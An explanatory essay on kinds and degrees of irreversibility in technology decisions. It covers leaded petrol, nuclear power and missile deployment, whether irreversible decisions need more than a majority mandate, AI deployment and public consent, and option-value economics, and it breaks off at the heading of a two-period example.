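# Kinds and degrees of irreversibility in civilization-scale technology decisions

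## What makes a technology decision irreversible, and by how much

A technology decision is irreversible if it has consequences that no one can later undo. Irreversibility comes in degrees. A government can shut a nuclear power station within months but must still guard its waste for longer than any state has lasted. A city that tears up its tramlines can lay them again two generations later, but at many times the price. Irreversibility matters most when a single decision affects a whole society and the people later born into it. Adopting nuclear power and allowing lead in petrol were such decisions. Transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the industrial revolution, could lead to others.

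Lawyers, ecologists, economists and physicians mean different things by irreversibility. Much of the confusion clears up once we ask what someone would have to undo, who would have to undo it, and how closely they would have to restore the old state.

### Repealing a decision and restoring the world

Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, a German dissertation on democratic theory, distinguishes revisable decisions from reversible ones. A decision is revisable if a later authority can repeal the rule or permission it created, and reversible if people can restore the earlier state of the world or one that serves as well. Andrae treats revisability as a matter of law and procedure, and we cannot infer from it what has changed outside the law. Revisability is also easy to achieve, since in most legal systems a later law overrides an earlier one.

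Andrae holds that revisability is neither sufficient nor necessary for reversibility. It is not sufficient because a formally successful repeal may have no effect. For example, a parliament that withdraws permission to drain a marsh does not refill the marsh. It is not necessary because a telephone company with an irrevocable licence can still take down its mast, and the hill will look as it did before. A minister who defends a new technology on the ground that parliament can always change its mind is addressing only revisability. For simplicity, Andrae assumes in most of his analysis that the world changes along with the rules, but this is uncertain for large technologies.

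A technology decision's consequences are strictly irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier state, and practically irreversible if restoration is possible but too expensive or slow for anyone to undertake. Andrae explains the difference in terms of the options open to a society. A strictly irreversible choice puts some of them out of reach, even in theory. For example, a country that has built nuclear reactors can switch to renewable energy, but it will still have radioactive waste to store for about ten thousand years. A country that never built reactors has all the same options, plus a future without that waste. Andrae concludes that the reversible course is better in the long run, although he allows that the reactors may have brought cheaper electricity in the meantime.

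Under practical irreversibility, all the options remain available, but some become costly. Andrae thinks this is the more important case in practice, and finds it in currency reforms, in the change from central planning to a market economy, and in very large building projects. He counts a cost as prohibitive only when a whole society is unwilling to bear it, even though it would prefer the alternative. Demolishing the Palace of the Republic, the East German parliament building in Berlin, cost more than 100 million euros, but this was not prohibitive, because Germany paid it. The test is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because it depends on what a future society will want and be able to afford. The same decision may therefore be reversible for a rich country but not for a poor one.

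The line between strict and practical irreversibility also moves. Andrae hesitates to call even the extinction of a species strictly irreversible, because it is often hard to prove that a species has died out, and someone may one day breed it again by artificial means. Calling a change strictly irreversible makes a claim about every technique that anyone will ever invent. The claim is safest when the thing lost was valuable as that particular thing, as a human life is.

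### Three senses and one definition

Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows in one direction. This leads to an old objection that the word "irreversible" would not distinguish some losses from others. Spiekermann replies in *Irreversible loss* (2022) that a sensible conception of irreversibility can avoid this objection. Avoiding it requires specifying which kind of irreversibility one means.

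Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term. For each, he asks what sort of thing it applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics, a process is irreversible if it increases entropy overall, as when a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. Every process on the scale of daily life is irreversible in this sense. Because the thermodynamic sense is free of value judgments and applies to both a dam and a wind farm, it cannot help anyone choose between them.

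Physicians use the word more narrowly, for damage to an organ that will not recover its function, with or without treatment. This judgment requires an idea of what a healthy organ does. Economists apply the word to commitments, such as money spent on a tunnel that has no other use and no buyer. A single project can be irreversible in all three senses. When a dam is built, the concrete sets (thermodynamic), the fish that spawned upstream die out (close to the medical sense), and the treasury cannot get back what it spent (economic). Even if the dam could be sold, the sale would not bring back the fish. Sunstein makes a distinction that cuts across Manson's, separating the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, which economists call option value, from the loss of unique things.

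For decisions that affect a whole society, the most useful definition of reversibility is "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system", from the ecological economist Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013). Reversibility runs by degrees from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. Three variables determine where a decision falls on it: duration of impacts, revoking costs, and substitutability, which is how far something else can replace what was lost.

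Of these variables, what counts as a substitute must be settled first, because only then does it make sense to ask what revoking a decision would cost. Verbruggen says revocability can then be measured by revoking costs, which change over time. A decision may be cheap to revoke in its first year and ruinously expensive to revoke in its twentieth. The cost can also fall, for example when engineers find a cheaper way of cleaning up.

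People disagree most about substitutability, because it depends on how much weight they give to a thing's function and how much to its identity. Andrae leans towards function, writing that the restored state need only be equivalent in use to the old one. His example is the listed railway station in Stuttgart. If it were demolished, the original would be gone, but a faithful copy would serve nearly as well. Katz, in *Replacement and irreversibility*, takes the opposite view of nature. Ecological restoration replaces the old entities with new ones, and he sees this as an attempt "to reverse the irreversible". A replanted forest may hold as much carbon and as many birds as the one that loggers felled, but these measurements can't settle whether the felling was reversible.

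### Reversible for whom

Even when two parties agree on what counts as a substitute, a change may be reversible for one and irreversible for the other, because what counts as a long time or a high cost depends on the means and values of the people affected. Soil erosion can be irreversible for a farming village even though soil forms again on a geological timescale and a better-equipped country could bring in new soil by lorry.

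Damage can be reversible for some people and irreversible for others, as a case in Tanzania shows. In Kisarawe District a British company, Sun Biofuels, leased land for 99 years to grow jatropha, a shrub with oily seeds, on close to 2,000 hectares. It destroyed a swamp from which villagers drew water in the dry months. They had lived 15 to 30 minutes' walk from water, and now some of them had to go as far as ten kilometres. The company went bankrupt five years after it started the plantation. Anyone with heavy machinery and title to the land could have dug out the swamp again, but the villagers had no money to hire the machinery, and a new foreign investor took over the land. The central government helped to arrange compensation but could not undo the transfer.

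Poverty also makes the next harm harder to reverse, because a community that has lost income can pay less for repairs. It may no longer be able to afford to reverse a change that it could have reversed last year, even though the change is no larger.

### A word that also judges

Natural scientists who write about irreversible environmental change often do not define the term. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed natural-science research on environmental changes caused by people. They searched three databases and had 14,705 records after removing duplicates. They screened a third of these by hand, with the help of software that learned from their choices, then went through 996 articles in full. They kept 91 articles, published between 1997 and 2023, in which irreversibility or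 reversibility played a key role in the argument or the results. The notion was a main category of the research in more than half of these, but 74.7 per cent of the 91 did not define it.

The articles and reports that do define irreversibility define it differently. Buhr and colleagues compare two glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its fifth assessment report, the IPCC called a disturbed state irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the disturbance took to come about. In its sixth, it compared the recovery time with "the time scale of interest" instead. A change that builds up over 300 years and takes another 300 to fade is not irreversible under the older definition, because recovery is no slower than the damage, but it is irreversible under the newer one for anyone whose interest extends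 over one century. The newer definition is more practical, but whoever sets the timescale decides what counts as irreversible. Two influential studies of climate tipping points in the sample used a "political" horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

Buhr and colleagues found that some scientists use the word relatively, for changes that will not reverse within a period that matters to people, which is close to practical irreversibility. Others use it categorically, for endings such as extinction, which is close to strict irreversibility. Buhr and colleagues also concluded that in environmental research the term has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do. More than half of the 91 articles made explicit claims about how managers or politicians should use the findings, and about a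 third proposed action. Of a further 319 articles that used the word only in passing, 38.1 per cent contained a warning.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they show only that the word and the warning often appear in the same article. An ecologist reporting the death of a reef might well give a warning whatever words she used. Common usage supports the conclusion better. Teaching a whole population to read is about as hard to undo as building a dam, yet hardly anyone calls literacy irreversible, because hardly anyone wants it reversed. The search was also limited to the words themselves, in English, and excluded research centred on human well-being, so the findings apply to technology policy only by analogy. Even so, when an official report calls a step irreversible, the timescale and the judgment that the change is bad are worth identifying and weighing separately.

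### Four ways in which decisions become hard to undo

A change to a living or physical system is ecologically irreversible if the system does not recover, on the timescale that matters, after the cause is removed. A farmer who clears and ploughs a steep hillside may lose the topsoil in a few wet winters. Even if he then stops ploughing, the soil will take centuries to form again.

Technological lock-in is the continued use of a technology because switching has become too costly, even where an alternative would be better. Andrae describes how enough earlier choices of one option can make it superior to all its rivals, including those that were more efficient at the start. Plug shapes are an everyday example, because no country would now replace every socket in every house for a slightly better design.

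Informational irreversibility applies to knowledge, computer code and the weights (trained parameters) of AI models. Once many people have copied them, no one can take them back, and deleting the original achieves little.

Political entrenchment occurs when a distribution of power or a set of rules becomes hard to change by ordinary political means. For example, the chairman of an allotment society who gains control over admissions can choose the people who will vote on whether he stays. Sometimes the entrenchment is explicit and written down. Andrae mentions that the early constitutions of Arkansas, Pennsylvania and Tennessee contained provisions that were to remain "forever inviolate". Political entrenchment weakens the ability to revise decisions, whereas the other three kinds of irreversibility can arise under a law that any parliament is free to repeal.

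The four kinds often occur together. A new motorway can destroy a wetland, lead to car-dependent suburbs along its route, and create a haulage lobby that blocks any plan to close it.

### How to say by how much

The term "partly reversible" is too vague to use alone. It can mean that people can undo only some of a decision's consequences, or that they can undo all of them but only for some time, at some cost, or if they belong to the party that has the means. Six questions help specify the meaning. The first three follow Verbruggen's variables, and the others cover matters that a single cost figure would hide.

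- How long does reversal take? It is worth asking at the same time whether anyone can bring it about. A contributor to the medical ethics blog of the BMJ imagines a friend who tells a sufferer that the effects of a cold are entirely reversible. The cold will pass, but nobody can make it pass today, and the sufferer may fairly doubt that it is reversible in every sense that matters.
- What does it cost, in money and in the good things that people must give up along with the bad?
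- How complete is it? Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable not only when nothing can restore the earlier state, but also when what can be done is not enough. The harm that remains after the best available attempt at reversal is the residual loss.
- How likely is it to succeed? A method that has worked many times and a method that exists only in a proposal may carry the same estimated cost.
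- Who can carry it out, and do the people who suffer the harm have any hold over them?
- Until when? Many decisions stay reversible for a while and then cease to be, sometimes without anyone noticing the day.

The answers can indicate different degrees of irreversibility. For example, a reversal can be quick, cheap and almost certain to work but still leave a large residual loss.

### Leaded petrol

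In the 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Other countries followed, and for half a century most of the world's cars released lead into the air. In the 1970s the United States began to cut the amount refiners could add, and from 1996 it banned the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles. Algeria, the last country to sell it at filling stations, stopped in 2021. Governments could have revised the decision to allow lead at any time. The decision affected at least three things: the engines and refineries, the ground where lead settled, and the children who breathed and swallowed it.

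Some parts of the decision to put lead in gasoline take much longer to reverse than others. A regulator can sign a ban in an afternoon, but replacing the machinery took years. Refiners needed new equipment to make good fuel without lead, and many older engines relied on lead to protect their valves and stayed on the road until their owners scrapped them. Lead in roadside soil does not decay, and much of it stays where it fell. In the human body, lead leaves the blood within weeks or months but can remain in bone for decades, and the damage it does to a young child's brain lasts for life.

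The cost and completeness of reversal vary just as widely. Refiners knew other ways to prevent knocking and could cover the expense with a small increase in the price of fuel. Unleaded petrol does everything motorists wanted from the leaded kind, so in Verbruggen's terms the substitution is close to perfect. Governments could also dig out and replace the soil of every large city, but none has proposed to pay for it, so the soil contamination is practically irreversible. The average level of lead in young Americans' blood fell by more than nine tenths between the late 1970s and the 2010s, mostly thanks to the end of leaded petrol, but also to the removal of lead from paint and food cans. Children born later benefited greatly, but the earlier ones did not regain the intelligence and self-control they had lost, and this is the residual loss.

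Removing lead from fuel was also more likely to succeed than treating the children it had harmed. Once governments insisted, refiners could change the fuel using known engineering. Drugs that bind lead lower the level in a child's blood, but in trials they have not restored performance on tests of thinking. Legislators, oil companies and carmakers had the power to act. A mother who lived beside a main road could do almost nothing about the traffic, and poor countries with old refineries had to wait until they could rebuild them or import cleaner fuel.

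The decision to use leaded petrol was reversible for society but not for the children exposed to it. A ban in 1990 would have ended the emissions as surely as a ban in 1980. However, a ban could protect a child only if it came within the first few years of life, when the brain is most vulnerable. A country that delayed its ban by a year could still change its fuel the year after, but by then another group of children would be too old for the ban to protect them.

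### Deployment and special authorization

How reversible an AI decision is also depends on the specific act. Deploying an AI system means putting it to use outside testing. A company can use the system internally, sell access to it as a service running on computers the company controls, or publish the weights so that anyone can copy, run and modify the model, which is known as open weights. The same model may be deployed in all of these ways in turn, and each leaves something different to undo. After publishing the weights, a company can still shut down its own service, but not the copies on other people's machines.

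Special authorization is approval beyond what ordinary law or a bare majority requires, such as a dedicated act of parliament, a qualified majority, a referendum or an international agreement. In Germany, as Andrae notes, changes to the constitution need two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. This requirement depends on the kind of rule politicians want to change, not on the effects of the change. Even a constitutional amendment with no physical effect must meet it, while an ordinary statute can pass by a simple majority however long its consequences will last.

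## The view that irreversible decisions need more than an ordinary mandate

Some democratic theorists have argued that the majority a decision needs should depend on its consequences as well as on the kind of rule it would change. In their view, a parliament may settle most questions by a bare majority, but not those that no later parliament could reopen.

1. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result partly because they may win a later vote and undo it.
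2. If the consequences are irreversible, the losers cannot undo them even if they win every later vote.
3. They therefore have less reason to accept an irreversible decision than a reversible one.
4. A decision has democratic authority only if the losers have enough reason to accept it, and a bare majority does not give them enough once they have no prospect of undoing it.
5. An irreversible decision therefore needs more than a bare majority.

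The conclusion does not specify what else an irreversible decision needs. It could be a special authorization, such as a larger majority, a dedicated statute or a referendum, or a constitution could take the matter out of politics altogether. The fourth step is the hardest to defend, because one can agree that the losers have less reason to accept an irreversible decision and still think they have enough.

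In *The Limits of Legitimation*, Vobruba (2006) asks when outvoted minorities in the European Union will go along with a majority instead of leaving. He is concerned with their motives for accepting a decision, not with whether their acceptance is justified. Majority decisions are easier to reach than unanimous ones, because fewer people have to agree, and easier to enforce than commands, because only the losers still need convincing. This advantage disappears if the losers refuse to go along. Vobruba expects them to accept a decision more readily if they think it is reversible, since they may one day be the majority. He does not test this hypothesis on actual votes.

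Andrae holds that majority rule is legitimate only if a minority that becomes the majority can revise the old majority's decisions. Otherwise the first majority to vote on a question would rule over all later ones. This shows that laws should be revisable, but to show that their consequences should be reversible, we also need the premise that a right to repeal is worth little if repeal changes nothing that people care about.

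### Repairable mistakes

The idea behind the argument is much older than the argument. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in the early 1830s, wrote in *Democracy in America* (1835) that the Americans' great privilege was being able to make mistakes they could repair. He did not think voters chose especially wisely, and he believed a democracy learns the truth only from experience. Many peoples, he thought, would perish while they waited for the results of their errors. His remark supports the argument only in part. If the greatest strength of democratic government is that it corrects itself, the case for it is weaker where correction is impossible, but Tocqueville did not propose requiring larger majorities for any decision.

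The political scientist Adam Przeworski put the point more sharply in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), a book about reform in Eastern Europe and Latin America: "The essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively". Andrae observes that this sentence has real content only if people can both revise decisions and reverse their consequences. On that reading, however, it is false of every democracy that has existed, since all of them have fought wars, felled forests or built cities. It is more plausible as a claim about power and rules, meaning that no party wins permanently and a later parliament can change any law. Much like Vobruba, Przeworski argues that losers obey because they expect to do better later under the same institutions. A party can still expect this after losing one vote on an irreversible decision, provided that enough other questions remain open.

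### Reactors and missiles in West Germany

The argument took its full form in West Germany in the early 1980s, in disputes over nuclear power and nuclear missiles. Protesters had occupied the building site of a planned reactor at Wyhl and tried to storm another at Brokdorf. In 1979, NATO had decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own, and the Pershing II missiles were to go to West Germany. The governments behind these projects had won their elections fairly, so their opponents began to ask whether a fair majority was enough for such decisions.

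Guggenberger and Offe (1984), in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the limits of majority democracy"), collected essays on the politics and sociology of majority rule. According to Zürn (2013), in *„Critical Citizens“ oder „Critical Decisions“*, they examined the limits of majority rule mainly in light of irreversible decisions. Vobruba cites one contributor, the lawyer Christoph Gusy, for the claim that conflicts over the future become less heated if politicians can reverse their decisions. The sociologist Claus Offe contributed an essay on whether majority decisions can confer legitimacy.

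In the preface to *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, which reprints the essay, Offe (2003) explains that political institutions, unlike traffic rules, come with reasons why people should follow them. Those reasons include assumptions about the society around the institution, and if the assumptions turn out to be untrue, the institution loses some of its claim to obedience. Applied to majority rule, the argument in its most general form is that people accepted it on the assumption that later majorities could change what earlier ones decided, and that this assumption is untrue for some modern technologies.

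Offe's main example, which Andrae quotes, is nuclear waste, and he puts military and armaments decisions in the same class. He also questions a second assumption of the classical defence of majority rule, that citizens feel they belong to one national community with a common fate. If they no longer feel this, those who lose a vote have one less reason to accept the decision, whether or not it is reversible.

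Offe's remedy was to let citizens decide by majority where majority rule should apply, in what form and within what limits. The proposal is attractive because it keeps the majority in charge of its own powers, but that is also its weakness, since a majority that wants a reactor can vote to treat reactors as an ordinary matter. Requiring two thirds in the preliminary vote leads to a regress, because some earlier majority must have decided on that requirement. Constitutions escape the regress in practice because their makers list the special matters before anyone knows which side the list will favour in a particular dispute. But the makers can list only the matters they foresee, and these seldom include new technologies.

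### What Habermas claimed about the missiles

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas stated the argument most bluntly. *Herbst 83* ("Autumn 83"; Habermas, 1985) brings together a talk from September 1983, a few weeks before the large demonstrations against the missiles, and an essay he wrote shortly after them. The talk mainly defends civil disobedience. Habermas raises majority rule because he has to identify the wrong that could justify the protesters in breaking the law.

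Habermas does not think the missiles plainly violated basic rights, as racial segregation had in the United States, and he does not accuse the West German government of failing in its duty to preserve international peace. He turns instead to Erhard Eppler, a leading figure in the peace movement. Eppler argued that the United States now wanted to be able to win a limited nuclear war, that the Pershing II could knock out the Soviet command within minutes, and that West Germany would therefore become a prime target. Habermas does not insist that Eppler was right, and he allows that the government may hold another view, win majorities for it and act on it by all legal means. But on Eppler's reading, he thinks, one may ask whether a simple majority in the Bundestag is too weak a basis for a decision that affects the survival of whole peoples.

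Habermas then quotes Helmut Simon, a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, who had asked a church congress in Hanover whether the missiles could be deployed without a formal statute passed after public debate, whether West Germany could consent to weapons that only the American president could order anyone to use, and whether a simple majority was enough for decisions that a new majority could not simply reverse and that could be deadly for everyone if they were wrong. The last question covers only those irreversible decisions that also risk killing everyone. Simon wanted to put the use of weapons of mass destruction beyond any vote, as earlier generations had done with slavery, and did not recommend requiring a larger majority.

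Habermas himself claims that majority rule confers legitimacy only under certain minimum conditions. One is that there are no born minorities, meaning groups bound to lose because a society has split into separate cultures and identities. He adds, "Nor may the majority take irreversible decisions." He does not define "irreversible", and he does not derive the condition from the losers' hope of winning later. People vote with limited time and information, and he judges majority rule by how close the results come to what they would have agreed on after full discussion, or at least to a fair compromise. The link to irreversibility is easy to infer, since a hasty vote is a tolerable substitute for full agreement while the discussion continues and may still change the outcome.

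Habermas suspects that this justifies civil disobedience against missiles that lacked sufficient democratic backing. He does not call for a qualified majority, and he stresses that defending civil disobedience is not the same as calling for it. Protesters may break rules only symbolically and without violence, they must accept the risk of prosecution, and their aim must be to make the majority think again. In the later essay he adds that, according to opinion polls, a majority of voters shared the protesters' aim. If so, part of their grievance was that the Bundestag did not represent the majority, and that part does not depend on irreversibility.

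In a note, Habermas answers the objection that the West German government also relied on narrow majorities in the early 1970s to push through its treaties with the Soviet Union and other Eastern states. He asks in reply whether anyone could see these treaties in the same historical and moral light as civil rights or the outlawing of weapons of mass destruction. This reply does not support the condition about irreversible decisions, because the treaties accepted the borders that the war had left, and their supporters hoped this would last. If a narrow majority was still enough for the treaties, then whether a decision needs more depends on its moral importance, and irreversibility is at most one part of that.

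The later history of both disputes is also a problem for the argument. The Bundestag approved the missiles in November 1983. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish the whole class of weapon, and by 1991 the Pershing II had been eliminated. Simon and Habermas could reply that nobody could have reversed a nuclear war, and that the missiles had made one more likely. That is fair, but it widens the category to every decision that might lead to something irreversible. Supporters of the missiles believed that rejecting them would make war more likely, so by that reasoning rejecting them would also have needed special authorization.

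Nuclear power is a better example. German governments legislated to phase it out, then to extend it, then to phase it out again, and the last reactors closed in 2023. An ordinary majority could revise the permission to run reactors at any point, but it could not undo the waste they had already produced.

### Equality and accuracy

Another reason to accept a majority decision, besides the losers' hope of winning later, is that majority rule treats voters as equals. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every set of votes, counts all voters alike, favours neither option, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. A two-thirds rule favours leaving things as they are. On this account, someone who loses a vote on a dam has had the same say as everyone else, even if the dam is permanent.

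Defenders of the argument can reply that equality should also hold over time, since a majority that takes an irreversible decision has a power over the matter that no later majority will have. Andrae extends this idea by imagining a vote in which the unborn take part. Concern for later generations is a good reason to take irreversible decisions carefully, but it gives little support to requiring larger majorities, because two thirds of the living can neglect the unborn as easily as half can. Andrae cites Offe's observation that we meet our great-grandchildren at most, and so need not fear reproach from anyone born later.

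A sense of belonging can also make people accept defeat. Georg Simmel, the sociologist on whom Vobruba draws, distinguished between a minority that gives in because resistance is useless and one that regards the majority's decision as the decision of a whole to which both groups belong. The second kind of minority may accept even an irreversible defeat. Vobruba agrees that reversibility matters more where this sense of belonging is weak. If he is right, the fourth step of the argument is true only of some societies, and a general rule about irreversible decisions would be too strict for closely knit ones.

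Majority rule may also be a good way to find the right answer. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If 101 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of judging a project correctly, a bare majority gives the correct verdict about 84 times in 100. A two-thirds rule requires 68 votes, so a good project would pass less than once in 100 times. A bad project would pass about 16 times in 100 under a bare majority and almost never under the two-thirds rule.

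Which rule is better depends on how bad each mistake is. If good and bad projects are equally common, the two-thirds rule does better in this example only if approving a bad project is more than about five times as bad as rejecting a good one. The numbers are only illustrative, because real voters do not judge independently. But defenders of the argument can reply that a reversible bad decision does harm only until people reverse it, whereas an irreversible one does harm indefinitely, which may easily make the mistake five times as bad. This is a good reply, but it does not depend on the losers or their prospects. It justifies a higher threshold by the size of the possible harm, so someone who disagrees about the harm can reject the threshold.

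### Vetoes and the status quo

A two-thirds rule lets slightly more than a third of the voters block a proposal, whether from conviction or to be paid for their consent. Those who profit from existing arrangements are often the keenest supporters of demanding procedures. Vobruba describes how Spain, which benefited from the European Union's Cohesion Fund for poorer member states, insisted during the Treaty of Nice negotiations that any change to the fund's rules should need unanimity until 2007. Spain did not openly defend the payments themselves.

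The strongest reply is that bare-majority rule is also biased, in favour of irreversible proposals. Vobruba notes that supporters of European integration tend to treat a vote against a further step as provisional and a vote in favour as final. They can keep trying, and they need to succeed only once. If a proposal has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time it comes to a vote, the chance that it passes at least once in ten votes is about 89 per cent. A higher threshold can offset this advantage, as can a rule that a rejected proposal may not return for some years. Unlike the original argument, this reply does not depend on what the losers think or feel, and it applies only to decisions that are hard to take back.

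However, a rejected proposal can be put to the vote again only if the opportunity is still there. Zürn argues that majorities who benefit from the status quo often block changes at the expense of minorities and future generations. His examples include public debt, neglected education and the climate. He asks whether a decision by a majority of Americans not to cut emissions is still democratic when people on Pacific islands lose their homes forever. A two-thirds requirement for climate laws would make such refusals more common. Defenders of the requirement could demand special authorization for omissions too, but then neither course could go ahead without it. Every voting rule needs a default for when no option reaches the threshold, and we cannot use irreversibility to choose that default when both courses have irreversible consequences.

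Vobruba favours combining qualified majorities for the basic questions of European integration with a right to leave the union. A right to leave is better than a veto in that it protects the losers without letting them stop everyone else. But it works only for decisions whose effects are confined to members, so it would not protect a country from a decision that alters the atmosphere.

The argument about irreversible decisions is most dangerous when it leads people who distrust majorities to accept something worse, which is rule by those who claim to know better. *Democratic majority principle in trouble?*, a 2020 article in a technology assessment journal, recalls that the philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether a benevolent tyrant might have to replace democratic institutions to avert a catastrophe. The article rejects this because every kind of centralism has its own problems of legitimacy,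 and looks instead to an ethics of prudence for reasons to suspend the majority principle occasionally. Zürn finds that in many countries people trust courts and expert bodies more than parliaments and parties. He offers his account of majority decisions as a possible explanation for this, expressly not as a justification, and concedes that his survey data are not enough to confirm it. The argument about irreversible decisions is safest when it leads to wider agreement among citizens or their representatives.

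### Wars and budgets

If irreversible consequences were enough to require special authorization, almost every government decision would require it. Andrae calls wars the extreme case, because no one can restore the lives they take. Ordinary budgets also have irreversible effects. If a council closes a school for two years, reopening it does not give the pupils those years back. He also cites an economic analysis of how governments constrain their successors, which uses Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the settlement policy of Likud governments in Israel as examples. All of these policies rested on ordinary majorities.

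Defenders can accept the example of war, because many countries already treat it as special. From 1968, West Germany's constitution required two thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag to declare a state of defence. Budgets, by contrast, come round every year. The parents who lost the school may win next year's dispute over the clinic, so they can still hope for later gains even if they never get the school back. Defenders can therefore narrow the second step of the argument and claim that the losing side loses its reason to accept a decision only if the irreversible consequences are so large that no later victory could make up for them.

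This narrower version is much more plausible, but officials could no longer apply it mechanically. Someone has to judge how large the consequences are and whether anything could compensate for them, and the two sides in a dispute will disagree about both. Most technology decisions are also partly reversible, and the views ultimately differ on whether the argument still holds for such decisions.

### When firms decide and no one votes

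The argument was originally about votes, but companies largely decide for themselves what advanced AI to build and when to deploy it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has asked how much permission AI developers need from society before they change it irrevocably. Clark is one of the people who would need that permission. His question implies that permission is a matter of degree, and it leaves open who would give it.

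The journalist Sigal Samuel argued in a 2024 essay for Vox that companies should not try to build artificial general intelligence, a general-purpose system that would outstrip human beings, without the public's agreement. She does not think people have given that agreement by using chatbots, because many of them know little about the costs and some use the technology only for fear of falling behind at work. Nor, in her view, does being happy to use a translation program amount to consenting to a machine that surpasses everyone. To the objection that the public is too ignorant to direct inventors, she replies that voters can decide whether certain kinds of AI should exist without settling technical details. She also argues that innovation can be stopped, citing human cloning and the treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and outer space.

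Samuel relies on the Roman maxim that what touches all should be decided by all. The maxim concerns who is affected by a decision, which is separate from whether the decision can be reversed. Interest rates affect everyone and are easy to change, while demolishing a village's only medieval barn is permanent but affects no one elsewhere. Irreversibility makes her case more urgent, because people who were not asked beforehand cannot reverse the decision afterwards, but her maxim would apply even if they could. The treaties she cites are also weaker precedents for public consent than for restraint, since governments negotiated them and most never put the question to their voters.

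In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. They would lift it only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump.

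Scientific consensus and public buy-in address different worries. Consensus is meant to get the facts right, which a majority vote cannot do. Buy-in concerns authority, since the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe. As a form of special authorization, the buy-in requirement is vague. The statement does not specify who would measure buy-in, in which countries, or whether 51 per cent would count as strong. A referendum, a treaty or even a series of opinion polls might satisfy the wording. This vagueness probably made it easier for people as far apart as Rice and Bannon to sign, but a law based on the statement would have to be more specific. The statement is clear, however, that no one may proceed until both conditions hold.

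The argument about majority rule does not transfer directly to private companies, because no one has outvoted the people who object to a company's plans, and so there is no result they might have reason to accept. A simpler argument is that if even an elected majority lacks the authority to impose an irreversible change on everyone, a company's board has even less claim to it. But companies do not ordinarily need a mandate. In a free society people may do what the law does not forbid, and no one had to ask voters before opening the first supermarket, although supermarkets changed town centres in ways that would be very hard to undo. This freedom is limited when an activity threatens others with serious harm to which they have not consented. People who object to a company's plans therefore have to appeal to harm and consent rather than to the hope of winning the next vote.

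The complaint is therefore stronger against a private decider, but it gives less support to requiring a qualified majority. Critics of a government with a narrow majority can demand a wider one, while critics of a company would first demand a public decision of any kind, much as Simon began by asking for a formal statute on the missiles. An ordinary law on advanced AI would meet much of the complaint. The original argument also implies that restricting a technology is easier to authorize than permitting it, because a bare majority may impose a ban that the next majority can lift, but permission for something irreversible would need a larger majority. Those who think that a ban also causes irreversible losses will reject this asymmetry.

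A national mandate also excludes people in other countries whom the decision affects. For Zürn, democratic legitimacy means that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If two thirds of the United States Congress authorized an American company to build superintelligence, Indonesians would have no more say than if the company had decided alone. They also could not leave the arrangement, whereas a member state can leave the European Union. Of the usual forms of special authorization, only an international agreement would give them a say, and only through their government.

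## The view that irreversibility is a cost to be weighed, and that delay has it too

Economists usually treat irreversibility as a cost to be weighed against a decision's benefits. Someone who takes an irreversible decision gives up the chance to choose differently after learning more, and should subtract the value of that chance from the expected benefits. If the remaining benefits are large enough, the decision is right. Requiring a larger majority for irreversible decisions, by contrast, makes them harder to take however much good they would do. Refusing or postponing a technology also causes irreversible losses, because people cannot go back to enjoy the benefits they missed in the meantime.

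### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in a 1974 article on environmental preservation. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either keep for recreation or open to loggers. The authorities do not yet know how much each use is worth. If they keep the forest, they can still open it to loggers later, but they cannot undo logging if they learn that the forest was worth more. Arrow and Fisher conclude that the authorities should count this lost option against logging. Fisher later specified three conditions for the argument to apply: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the courses is irreversible.

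In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry showed that people make irreversible decisions too often if they replace each uncertain outcome with its average and treat that average as certain. The average includes bad outcomes that they could have avoided by waiting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They point out that a firm that sinks money into an irreversible project gives up the option of waiting for news, so the project must be worth its cost plus the value of that option, rather than just more than its cost, as the usual rule requires. In their basic model the project's value moves at random, and the firm should wait until it reaches b/(b − 1) times the cost, where b falls towards 1 as the future becomes more uncertain. Suppose the interest rate is 4 per cent, the project would pay out 4 per cent of its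 value a year, and its value typically moves by 20 per cent a year. Then b is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the value typically moves by 40 per cent a year, the firm should wait for 3.7 times the cost. Even a firm that does not dislike risk gains from waiting, because it can drop the project if the news is bad.

### A two-period example

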